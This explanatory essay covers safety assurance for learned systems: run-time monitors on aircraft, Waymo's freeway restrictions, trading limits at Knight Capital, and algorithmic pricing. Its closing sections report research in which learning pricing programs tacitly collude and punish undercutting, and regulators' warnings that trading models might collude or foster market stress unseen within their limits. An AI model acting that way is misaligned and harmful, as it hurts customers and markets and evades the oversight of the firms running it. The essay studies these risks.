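The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard divided the delay into the time needed to process sensor data, reach a decision and start the recovery, and added the time the manoeuvre takes. It also allowed a safety buffer. Too large a buffer causes needless interventions, which that edition warned would undermine users' confidence and make operations less efficient.

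### What a proof covers

Software called a theorem prover can check this kind of reasoning. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and their NASA colleagues used one to verify a simplex system while treating the network as a black box. Their proof has three parts. First, the system must start in a safe state. Second, while the network is in control, the system must remain safe between checks, and whenever the monitor's condition fails, the aircraft must be in a state from which the recovery controller can take over. Third, the recovery controller must keep the aircraft safe starting from any such state.

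The team applied the method to a drone following another drone, a drone avoiding oncoming traffic and an aircraft confined to a circular area. The proofs represent the network only by assumptions about the aircraft's motion, such as a maximum speed. In the example of one drone following another, using the prover also revealed that the designers had to specify how often the monitor must sample the sensors before the proof would work.

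The proof covers only the formula that the computer checked. For a follower closing at 20 m/s on a stationary leader, with the same brakes and delay as in the wall example, the switching condition printed in the paper gives just under 40 metres, but the follower needs 42. The printed condition is probably a slip, since a longer delay cannot reduce the distance required, but copying it into a drone would make the monitor dangerous. Slagel and colleagues publish their proof files, and anyone using the result should check the condition there.

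### Learned controllers in the air

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. From December 2022 to September 2023, teams working with the US defence research agency DARPA flew it 21 times with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots on board could disengage the learned controller, and DARPA reported that they never had to do so during the dogfights.

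These flights are good evidence that a network trained largely in simulation can control a fast jet in difficult manoeuvres, but much weaker evidence about run-time assurance. Twenty-one flights are too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a million hours, and the final safeguard was a trained pilot. ASTM's standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function, but a small drone cannot carry one, and an operator on the ground may respond too late.

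A hazard analysis can look for failures before they happen. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), Hobbs and other colleagues studied a neural network flying as a wingman to a crewed aircraft. A run-time assurance system was meant to prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. They mapped the commands and information passing between the ground station, the lead pilot and the parts of the wingman, then worked out which commands would be unsafe, what could cause each one and what requirement would prevent it.

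The analysis produced safety requirements rather than a measured failure rate. This kind of analysis is useful because an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. For example, a turn that avoids the lead aircraft could carry the wingman across the geofence, so a designer must decide in advance which rule takes priority.

### What the monitor needs

The method depends on the aircraft having a safe fallback. A delivery drone can often hover or land, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, and one with a failed engine over a city may have no safe option. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, would require engineers to verify that the backup works from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. ASTM likewise counts a condition as covered only if the monitor can detect the danger there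 and a recovery function can deal with it.

The monitor also needs an accurate model of the aircraft. If the braking vehicle slows at 4 m/s² in the rain instead of 5, a trigger at 42 metres is too late, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Designers can plan for a range of braking strengths, but they must then set the trigger for the weakest, so the vehicle will brake earlier than necessary on dry days.

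A faulty sensor can make a correct monitor fail in the same way. If a range sensor read 5 metres too long, the vehicle would start braking only 37 metres from the wall and hit it at about 7 m/s. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor check that its inputs are valid, and that it keep working in conditions that disable the main system. Fog may disable both the network and the monitor if they share a camera.

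This is a particular problem when the network handles perception rather than control. A network that finds the runway in a camera image might identify a motorway as the runway. The monitor can check that the descent is smooth and the speed correct, but it cannot detect the mistake without another source of position. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a recommendation by Bloomfield and Rushby that designers compensate for a weakly assured component with either a strongly assured guard or a different secondary system. The second option is better for finding the runway, and the secondary system could use satellite navigation and a map of airports.

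### How good the network still has to be

ASTM presents run-time assurance as either a substitute for assuring the complex function at the design stage or an addition to it. Brat and Pai disagree with using it as a substitute and would keep the usual duty to assure the network. They note that ASTM tells designers not to use the method to make up for poor design, and argue that nobody can identify a poor design without assessing it.

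Even with a safety monitor, an aircraft's safety depends on how good the network is. Suppose the monitor's recovery fails once in every 100,000 uses. If it is needed once an hour, the aircraft will have an accident about once in 100,000 hours. If it is needed once in 10,000 hours, the accident rate falls to about one in a billion hours, assuming that network failures and recovery failures are independent. A perfect monitor would remove this difference, but no monitor with real sensors is perfect.

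The rate of rescues is useful to regulate because engineers can measure it without understanding the network. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard treated repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign of a fault in the complex function, and Brat and Pai recommend recording the monitor's data for later analysis. A limit on the rate of rescues could ground a network that often relied on its backup, even if it had never crashed an aircraft.

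### Extending the idea beyond flight

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme aims to apply similar reasoning in other fields. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government research funder, launched it in 2024 with £59 million. Under the original plan, AI would help experts build a mathematical model of a setting such as an electricity grid and write a precise specification of what counts as safe. A learned system would then have to supply a proof that its proposed actions met the specification within a stated level of risk, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone relied on the system.

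The plan is attractive because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the checker can be much simpler than the system it checks. The model and the specification are harder to write. Braking follows well-known laws of motion, and the requirement that the vehicle not hit the wall is undisputed. A power grid also obeys physical laws, but its model must include the weather and millions of customers. For an assistant that writes emails, nobody has a function h(x) that becomes negative when a message is harmful. The approach therefore suits controllers of physical systems much better than general-purpose models.

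### Europe's evidence about data and training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) relies less on a separate monitor and asks for more evidence about the learned system itself. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, divided AI into levels according to the role of the human user:

| Level | What the AI does | The human's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct interaction with the AI |
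| 1 | Helps a person understand a situation or choose an action | Makes every decision |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Oversees the system and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no intervention in real time | Is on call, or absent |

The levels measure how autonomous a system is, not how much harm its failure could cause. A Level 1 display that gives a pilot the wrong height can be more dangerous than a Level 3 machine that sorts spare parts. EASA therefore also requires more evidence when a failure could cause more harm.

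The agency uses "learning assurance" instead of tracing behaviour to written requirements. The maker must show that its training data are correct, complete and representative, and that the network performs well on cases it has not seen. This evidence applies within a declared operating domain, such as a range of heights, approach angles and weather. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest concept paper, explains that EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer may not know which requirement produced an output, but can tell whether it occurred in conditions the maker had declared and tested. Regulators of driverless cars also use operating domains.

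Showing that the tests cover the whole domain is difficult. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data and the model's stability in each one. For a runway detector, dividing eight conditions, such as distance, haze and the angle of the sun, into ten steps each would produce 100 million cells, and ten pictures per cell would require a billion pictures. Some combinations never occur, and simulation can supply others, but then the maker must show that the simulated pictures resemble real ones closely enough.

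The domain must also include every condition that matters. If the maker of a retinal model like D'Amour and Heller's had not listed the camera as a condition, it could have filled every cell and still missed the model's weakness on a new camera. A monitor can catch what the tests miss, which is a reason to combine the two approaches. The literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* found that no single method was enough at every level of criticality, since formal proof, run-time monitoring and architectural limits each met only some of the certification objectives.

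### The European proposals and learning in flight

EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They would apply the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and excludes adaptive models and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. A network with full control of an airliner would therefore have no route to approval under these rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to 120magl, that proposal is meant to fit the general framework into the rules for particular areas, such as airworthiness and air traffic management.

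On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, which it said added Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are not binding, but they indicate what evidence the agency may later require. EASA did not mention learning during operation in its announcement. Reinforcement learning does not require it, because a maker can train a controller in a simulator, lock its parameters and test the finished version before it flies.

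ASTM's standard is more open to adaptive models, and one of its appendices covers run-time assurance for a neural network that adapts while controlling a drone. In principle the monitor can work the same way for such a network as for any other, because its guarantee does not depend on how the network produces commands. But the monitor may have to intervene more or less often as the network learns, so an intervention rate measured before approval could soon be out of date. EASA's exclusion is sensible until makers can show that they would notice such a change in time.

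For Level 3, the concept paper offers two forms of oversight, according to mefby. A person may watch remotely and step in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system may supervise instead. The independent system closely resembles a run-time monitor, so the European approach gets closer to ASTM's as the human role shrinks. Remote oversight has the same timing problem as braking. If an operator needs ten seconds to understand an alert, an aircraft moving at 100 m/s travels a kilometre before the operator acts.

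The paper would also let an EASA board lower the required assurance level by one step if a maker could show that an AI system made flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This corrects a bias, since a rule that counts only an AI system's failures may keep out a system that would prevent more accidents than it caused. However, the safety gain is hard to prove before the system enters service, so the paper provides for "shadow operations", in which the system runs alongside normal operations to collect data.

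Industry standards are not ready either. The joint European and American standard for developing machine-learning components, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft in October 2026, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*.

EASA's 2024 concept paper is limited to AI built for specific jobs, but it leaves some room for ready-made large language models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation. One of its examples is a system that suggests radio frequencies to pilots. A maker could declare a domain for that task and test a language model within it. Those tests would not cover the model's answer if a pilot asked how much fuel the aircraft needed to reach another airport, so the maker would have to block such questions or test those answers too.

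## Driverless cars and the conditions they may drive in

Driverless cars in California already operate under the kind of declared domain that EASA wants for aircraft. For cars, engineers call it the operational design domain. State law limits companies to running driverless cars in conditions the state has approved. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used this limit to take Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, off the state's freeways. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

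### What a domain covers

The usual dimensions of a domain are place, type of road, speed, time of day and weather. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* lists the domains of the three companies that had permission to deploy cars in early 2025:

| Company | Place | Time | Weather | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways around four metropolitan areas, and two long interstate routes | Daytime | No heavy fog, smoke or dust, no snowstorms, no flooded highways | 40 mph |
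| Nuro | Two counties south of San Francisco | All hours | Dry or wet roads, light rain, light to moderate fog | 25–35 mph |
| Waymo | Named counties and cities around San Francisco and Los Angeles | All hours | All rain, fog and other conditions | All speeds |

The Mercedes system drives in slow freeway traffic while a person sits ready to take over. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, yet their domain was far wider, and by 2025 its only real limit was location. Earlier permits were narrower. In 2018, the DMV let Waymo test empty cars on roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph (Automotive Fleet, *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, 2018). A wide domain is worth more to a robotaxi company but gives the regulator fewer conditions to enforce.

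The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes how a company gets its permit. The company states the domain in its application, and the DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. To drive in a larger area, the company must file an amended application and wait for approval. The commission, which regulates paid rides, then reviews the company's plan for protecting passengers. Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that new DMV rules of April 2026 also set minimum testing distances. Before applying to deploy, a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. A maker of heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles at each stage.

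### Why learned driving depends on the domain

In earlier driverless cars, neural networks mostly recognised objects, and programmers wrote much of the code that decided what to do about them. Companies have since handed more of those decisions to networks. In 2024, Tesla released driver-assistance software and said that a network trained on video had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in it. In Waymo's design, as the company described it in December 2025, a large trained model interprets the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it.

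When programmers wrote the rules, a regulator could at least ask whether they had considered road works, but with a learned planner it has to ask whether the car has encountered enough of them in tests and on the road. As with EASA's learning assurance, that evidence is valid only inside the declared domain, so the argument for safety depends more on the domain.

A run-time monitor like those on aircraft solves only part of the problem. It can brake for a barrier that the sensors have detected, but a monitor that checks only for obstacles will classify an empty lane behind a row of cones as safe.

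### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo robotaxis near Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo suspended freeway rides and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026), the US vehicle safety regulator.

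According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might enter a construction zone at speed either because it failed to recognise the zone or because it put too much weight on avoiding some other hazard. These faults need different remedies, since better perception would help only with the first. In the second, the car detects the closure but rates it the lesser danger.

Waymo gradually brought back freeway rides from late July. Its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned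 From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that a road crew had marked off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 11 November, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

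Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. By 30 November, Waymo still had no permanent remedy for the closed lanes, so it was keeping its cars off freeways except for tests with specialists at the wheel. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable for letting the cars back on freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

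The restriction is crude, since it also rules out the great majority of freeway trips, on which no lane is closed. But the DMV could impose it within days, without finding out what was wrong with the software. A narrower order, banning the cars from freeways only where there are road works, would have been useless, because the cars would have had to recognise the road works to obey it.

Waymo dealt with floods in a similar way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). A weather limit works better than one based on closed lanes because a company can use forecasts to keep its cars away from a storm before any of them reaches the water.

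### Who notices that a car has left its domain

Limits on where and when a driverless car may drive are easy to enforce, because the car can get its position from satellites and its map, and the time from a clock. Heavy rain is harder to judge, but the company can check the forecast. If a road crew closed a lane ten minutes ago, the closure may not be on any map, so the car has to recognise it using the same learned model that handles closures poorly. The conditions most likely to confuse a learned model are therefore often the hardest for it to detect.

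The United Nations rules, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply but the United States does not, also rely on the car to detect conditions it cannot handle. UN Regulation No. 157 took effect in 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, which a 2023 amendment raised to 130 km/h. The system must recognise when it is reaching its limits and ask the driver to take over. Events that call for such a request include road works, bad weather and approaching emergency vehicles. If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, so it has to detect road works from far away.

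UN regulators have since drawn up a regulation for automated driving systems in general, which relies less on detailed rules for one function. The maker presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its domain, and an auditor examines how the company manages safety.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, explains that Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4 on the industry's scale, which means they do all the driving under certain conditions with no human supervision. When such a car reaches its limits, there is no driver to take over, so it has to bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping somewhere out of the way. Remote staff can give it information, but they may not know that anything is wrong until the car requests help.

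Stopping also causes problems that grow with the size of the fleet, and hundreds of cars stopping at once can block traffic across a city. San Diego's transit agency raised this danger when it protested against Waymo's latest expansion, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the DMV, and approved the company's passenger plan in August 2026.

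California's April 2026 rules let officials redraw the domain in an emergency by sending a maker an electronic boundary. The maker must then direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars don't comply. The rule is sound for a fire that burns for hours, because the fire service knows about the danger and the cars don't have to detect it. It is too slow for a patrol car that starts holding back traffic just ahead, since a car at 65 mph travels more than two miles in two minutes. A similar feed of planned lane closures could have helped Waymo's cars, although crews move their cones during the night and don't always work where the plan puts them.

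### The Cruise crash

A car can also do serious harm inside its domain. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph.

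The street and the hour were within Cruise's permit, so a stricter check on the operating domain would not have helped. Few drivers could have avoided the first impact. The car then moved again because engineers had designed it to clear the road after a minor collision, and this movement caused further injuries. Pulling over is normally safe, but here choosing safely required knowing where the pedestrian was.

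A requirement on the car's actions suits this case better. For example, a regulator could forbid a driverless car from moving after it hits a person, or after any collision it cannot classify with confidence, until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. An inspector could test this without understanding the network. Cars would block some lanes after harmless bumps, and the rule would still depend on the car detecting the collision, though that is much easier than identifying what it hit.

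The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October 2023, saying, among other reasons, that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

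### Waymo's record on city streets

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and that they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. Its benchmark for human drivers is 3.77, so its cars had 82% fewer such crashes, or 841 fewer over the whole distance. They also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The reduction in injury crashes was 96% at intersections, but only 48% for crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another.

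The comparison covers surface streets only. Waymo's researchers based the human crash rate on police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for a federal estimate that 32% are not reported to the police.

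This last step affects the size of Waymo's reduction, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, which raises its crash rate. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data don't count such crashes against human drivers either. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

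IIHS independently analyzed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, counting only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the reduction Waymo itself reported. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not miles.

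The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. This is the right comparison for asking whether robotaxis have made the streets safer so far, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT whom Sataua interviewed, also points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles were driven by versions no longer on the road. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each group to compare. An average over several years could therefore hide, at least for a while, that a recent update had made the cars less safe.

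### How many miles prove safety

Statistics give a simple limit on what mileage can prove. Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is

P(no crashes) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

upper limit on r ≈ 3/n

Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a company would need to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ (1.2/100 million)) without a death. If one death occurs, the upper limit on the death rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, and the company needs roughly 395 million miles. In a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo and other cars waiting at a light.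 A count that ignores fault has to include this crash. Waymo accepts that it has not yet driven enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

Measuring the rate of frequent events takes far fewer miles than measuring the rate of rare ones, which is why the result for injury crashes is convincing. Even so, California's 50,000 test miles are too few to show that a system is as safe as a human driver, though they can expose a bad system. A company that finished them without an injury crash could conclude only that its rate was probably below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark.

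A good safety record in cities is not enough to show that a car is safe on freeways. Suppose a company has driven 270 million miles in cities and 5 million on freeways, all without a death. Pooling the miles gives an upper limit on the death rate of about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the national average. The freeway miles alone give a limit of 60 per 100 million, fifty times that average. The freeway rate may be very low, but the city miles would help to show this only if the two kinds of driving were alike. A car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph. With braking of 5 m/s², it needs about 84 metres to stop instead of 12 or 13. Freeways also have different hazards, such as a crew working on foot beside fast traffic.

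A danger like this can be entirely absent from crash counts. Waymo says that none of the eleven closed-lane entries in October and November caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in its injury figures. But eleven entries are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, eleven in a row without one would happen about one time in twenty. The DMV was right to act without waiting for a worker to be injured.

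To get back on the freeways, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Counting closures would be more informative than counting miles. If test cars met 300 closures and entered none of them, the upper limit on their failure rate would be about 1% per closure, and 3,000 closures with no entries would lower it to 0.1%. At that lower rate, a fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could still enter one every week. The test closures would also have to vary in lighting, signs and cone layout, as real ones do, and Waymo would have to test the software version it meant to release.

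## Trading and pricing algorithms

Limits on actions suit stock markets unusually well because share orders are easy to check. An order is a short message with a price and a quantity, and a simple program can compare both with fixed limits before the message reaches an exchange. By contrast, a rule about closed lanes helps only if a driverless car can recognise a closed lane. Pricing software is also harder to control with such limits than share trading, because sellers' programs can harm customers through a pattern of prices even when each price is lawful.

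### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders through the broker's connection. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), the broker's controls must block:

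- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders outside set limits on price or size, judged one by one or over a short period;
- orders that appear to be duplicates;
- orders in a security from anyone barred from trading it.

The broker sets the limits in its financial controls and must keep those controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through the broker cannot loosen them to suit its own software. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

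Like the cap on invoice payments, the rule applies the same checks to every order, whether it comes from a person, a ten-line script or a neural network.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known failure under the rule came from faulty code that programmers at Knight Capital had written themselves, without machine learning. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure, which happened on 1 August 2012.

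To join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight installed new code on its order router, which splits a customer's order into smaller ones. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, so flagged orders that reached that server started Power Peg. The function had originally stopped once the customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered the stop and did not retest the function. The server therefore kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded.

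In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

A limit on the total position would have stopped this. The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. If the positions grew at a steady pace, the account passed its limit in about one second. A limit on the size of each order would not have stopped the trading, because the average trade was for only about 100 shares. Knight also had a limit on price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

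Knight's staff could read every line of the code, but that did not help them stop the losses in time. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The position-monitoring tool did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The staff also removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Understanding a program is of limited use when it is losing $10 million a minute, so an automatic stop is valuable for hand-written code as well as learned models.

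The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year, and Knight had reviewed its compliance and concluded that its controls were adequate. In that review, it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). An inspector of any system with a limit on its actions should therefore try to exceed the limit, because the system may not enforce a limit that appears in its documentation.

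Even when a limit of this kind works, it mainly protects the broker. Knight's orders moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and some other investors paid more or received less as a result. A richer firm with a higher limit could have disturbed the market for longer without breaching that limit.

### Kill switches, testing and learned traders

European rules add controls on development and on emergencies. A 2017 regulation that supplements the EU's main law on financial markets requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. A firm must test an algorithm before first use and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from the live market. It must then release the algorithm cautiously, with limits on, for example, the number of securities and the value of orders. Its monitoring must produce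 alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

As with medical devices, the testing rules suit locked models better than adaptive ones. The kill switch works for both, but only if someone notices a problem.

Supervisors now worry that trading models could learn harmful behaviour that looks normal from inside one firm. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that models might collude without their managers intending it or knowing about it. Gary Gensler raised a similar concern about cooperation between trading algorithms when he chaired the SEC. A model could collude or make stress more likely while keeping every order within its limits on price, size and exposure.

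### How pricing programs learned to keep prices high

The clearest evidence that programs can learn to collude comes from a simulation. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each of two competing sellers a simple learning program. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the level a monopolist would choose. Customers tended to prefer the cheaper product but did not all switch to it. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them about the market or instructed them to cooperate.

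Each program used Q-learning, a form of trial and error. It kept a table with a row for every pair of prices from the previous period and a column for every price it could charge next, 3,375 cells in all. Each cell held an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updated one cell:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit now + δ × best Q in the next situation)

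Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The last term matters most for collusion. If a price cut earns more today but leads the rival to charge less too, the estimate for that cut will fall. At first the programs chose prices at random. In the team's main experiment, the share of random choices fell to about 2% after a million periods.

The team measured the outcome with

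Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is a seller's average profit at the end, π_N is its profit under ordinary competition and π_M is its profit if both sellers act as one monopolist. A value of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly profit. With the team's settings, π_N is about 0.223 per period and π_M about 0.337, so a seller earning 0.320 has a Δ of 0.85.

Δ was 0.85 in the main experiment and ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the learning settings the team tried. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Human subjects in similar experiments have usually found it hard to keep prices high with that many sellers.

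### Why neither program undercut the other

High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because a badly trained program might not have learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled and forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both then raised prices again, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. This response, which economists call punishment, made the original cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

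Simple arithmetic explains why punishment keeps prices up. Suppose each of two shops earns $150 a day at a high price and $100 under competition. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $190 for one day, after which both earn $100 for good. Undercutting gains $40 today and loses $50 on every later day. If a dollar tomorrow is worth δ dollars today, keeping the high price pays when

50 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 40

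which is true for any δ above about 0.44. The programs' punishments were milder and shorter than this, but the principle is the same.

Further checks support this account. When the team removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared. The extra profit also fell to 16% of the possible gain when δ was 0.35. After a small forced cut, both programs set prices below the reduced price before raising them again, whereas a program that only matched its rival's price would have stopped at that level.

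A limit on each action would not have helped here, because an honest shop might charge any of the 15 prices. Sellers often set limits on their pricing software, usually a minimum and a maximum price. The minimum prevents sales at a loss, but it can also stop prices from falling when customers would benefit.

### Would this happen in a real market?

The main objection is that the programs took a long time to settle, an average of 850,000 periods at typical settings. That is more than a year and a half if prices change every minute, and over 2,300 years if they change once a day.

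Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that a company could train its program in simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Training in advance therefore helps, but much of what each program had learned was specific to its partner. They also point out that millions of interactions can happen within days in financial markets.

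Another objection is that the result depends on the choice of program. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other standard learning methods in a market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price after 10 million periods, but two UCB programs facing each other kept prices close to the maximum. Critics have also questioned whether Q-learning programs really collude or merely explore too little. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, maintain that the collusion is genuine when programs explore at random. The experiments are strong evidence that programs can learn to collude, but they do not show how common this is.

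Evidence from real shops is scarcer. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used adoption decisions made by brand headquarters, which are less likely to reflect one station's circumstances.

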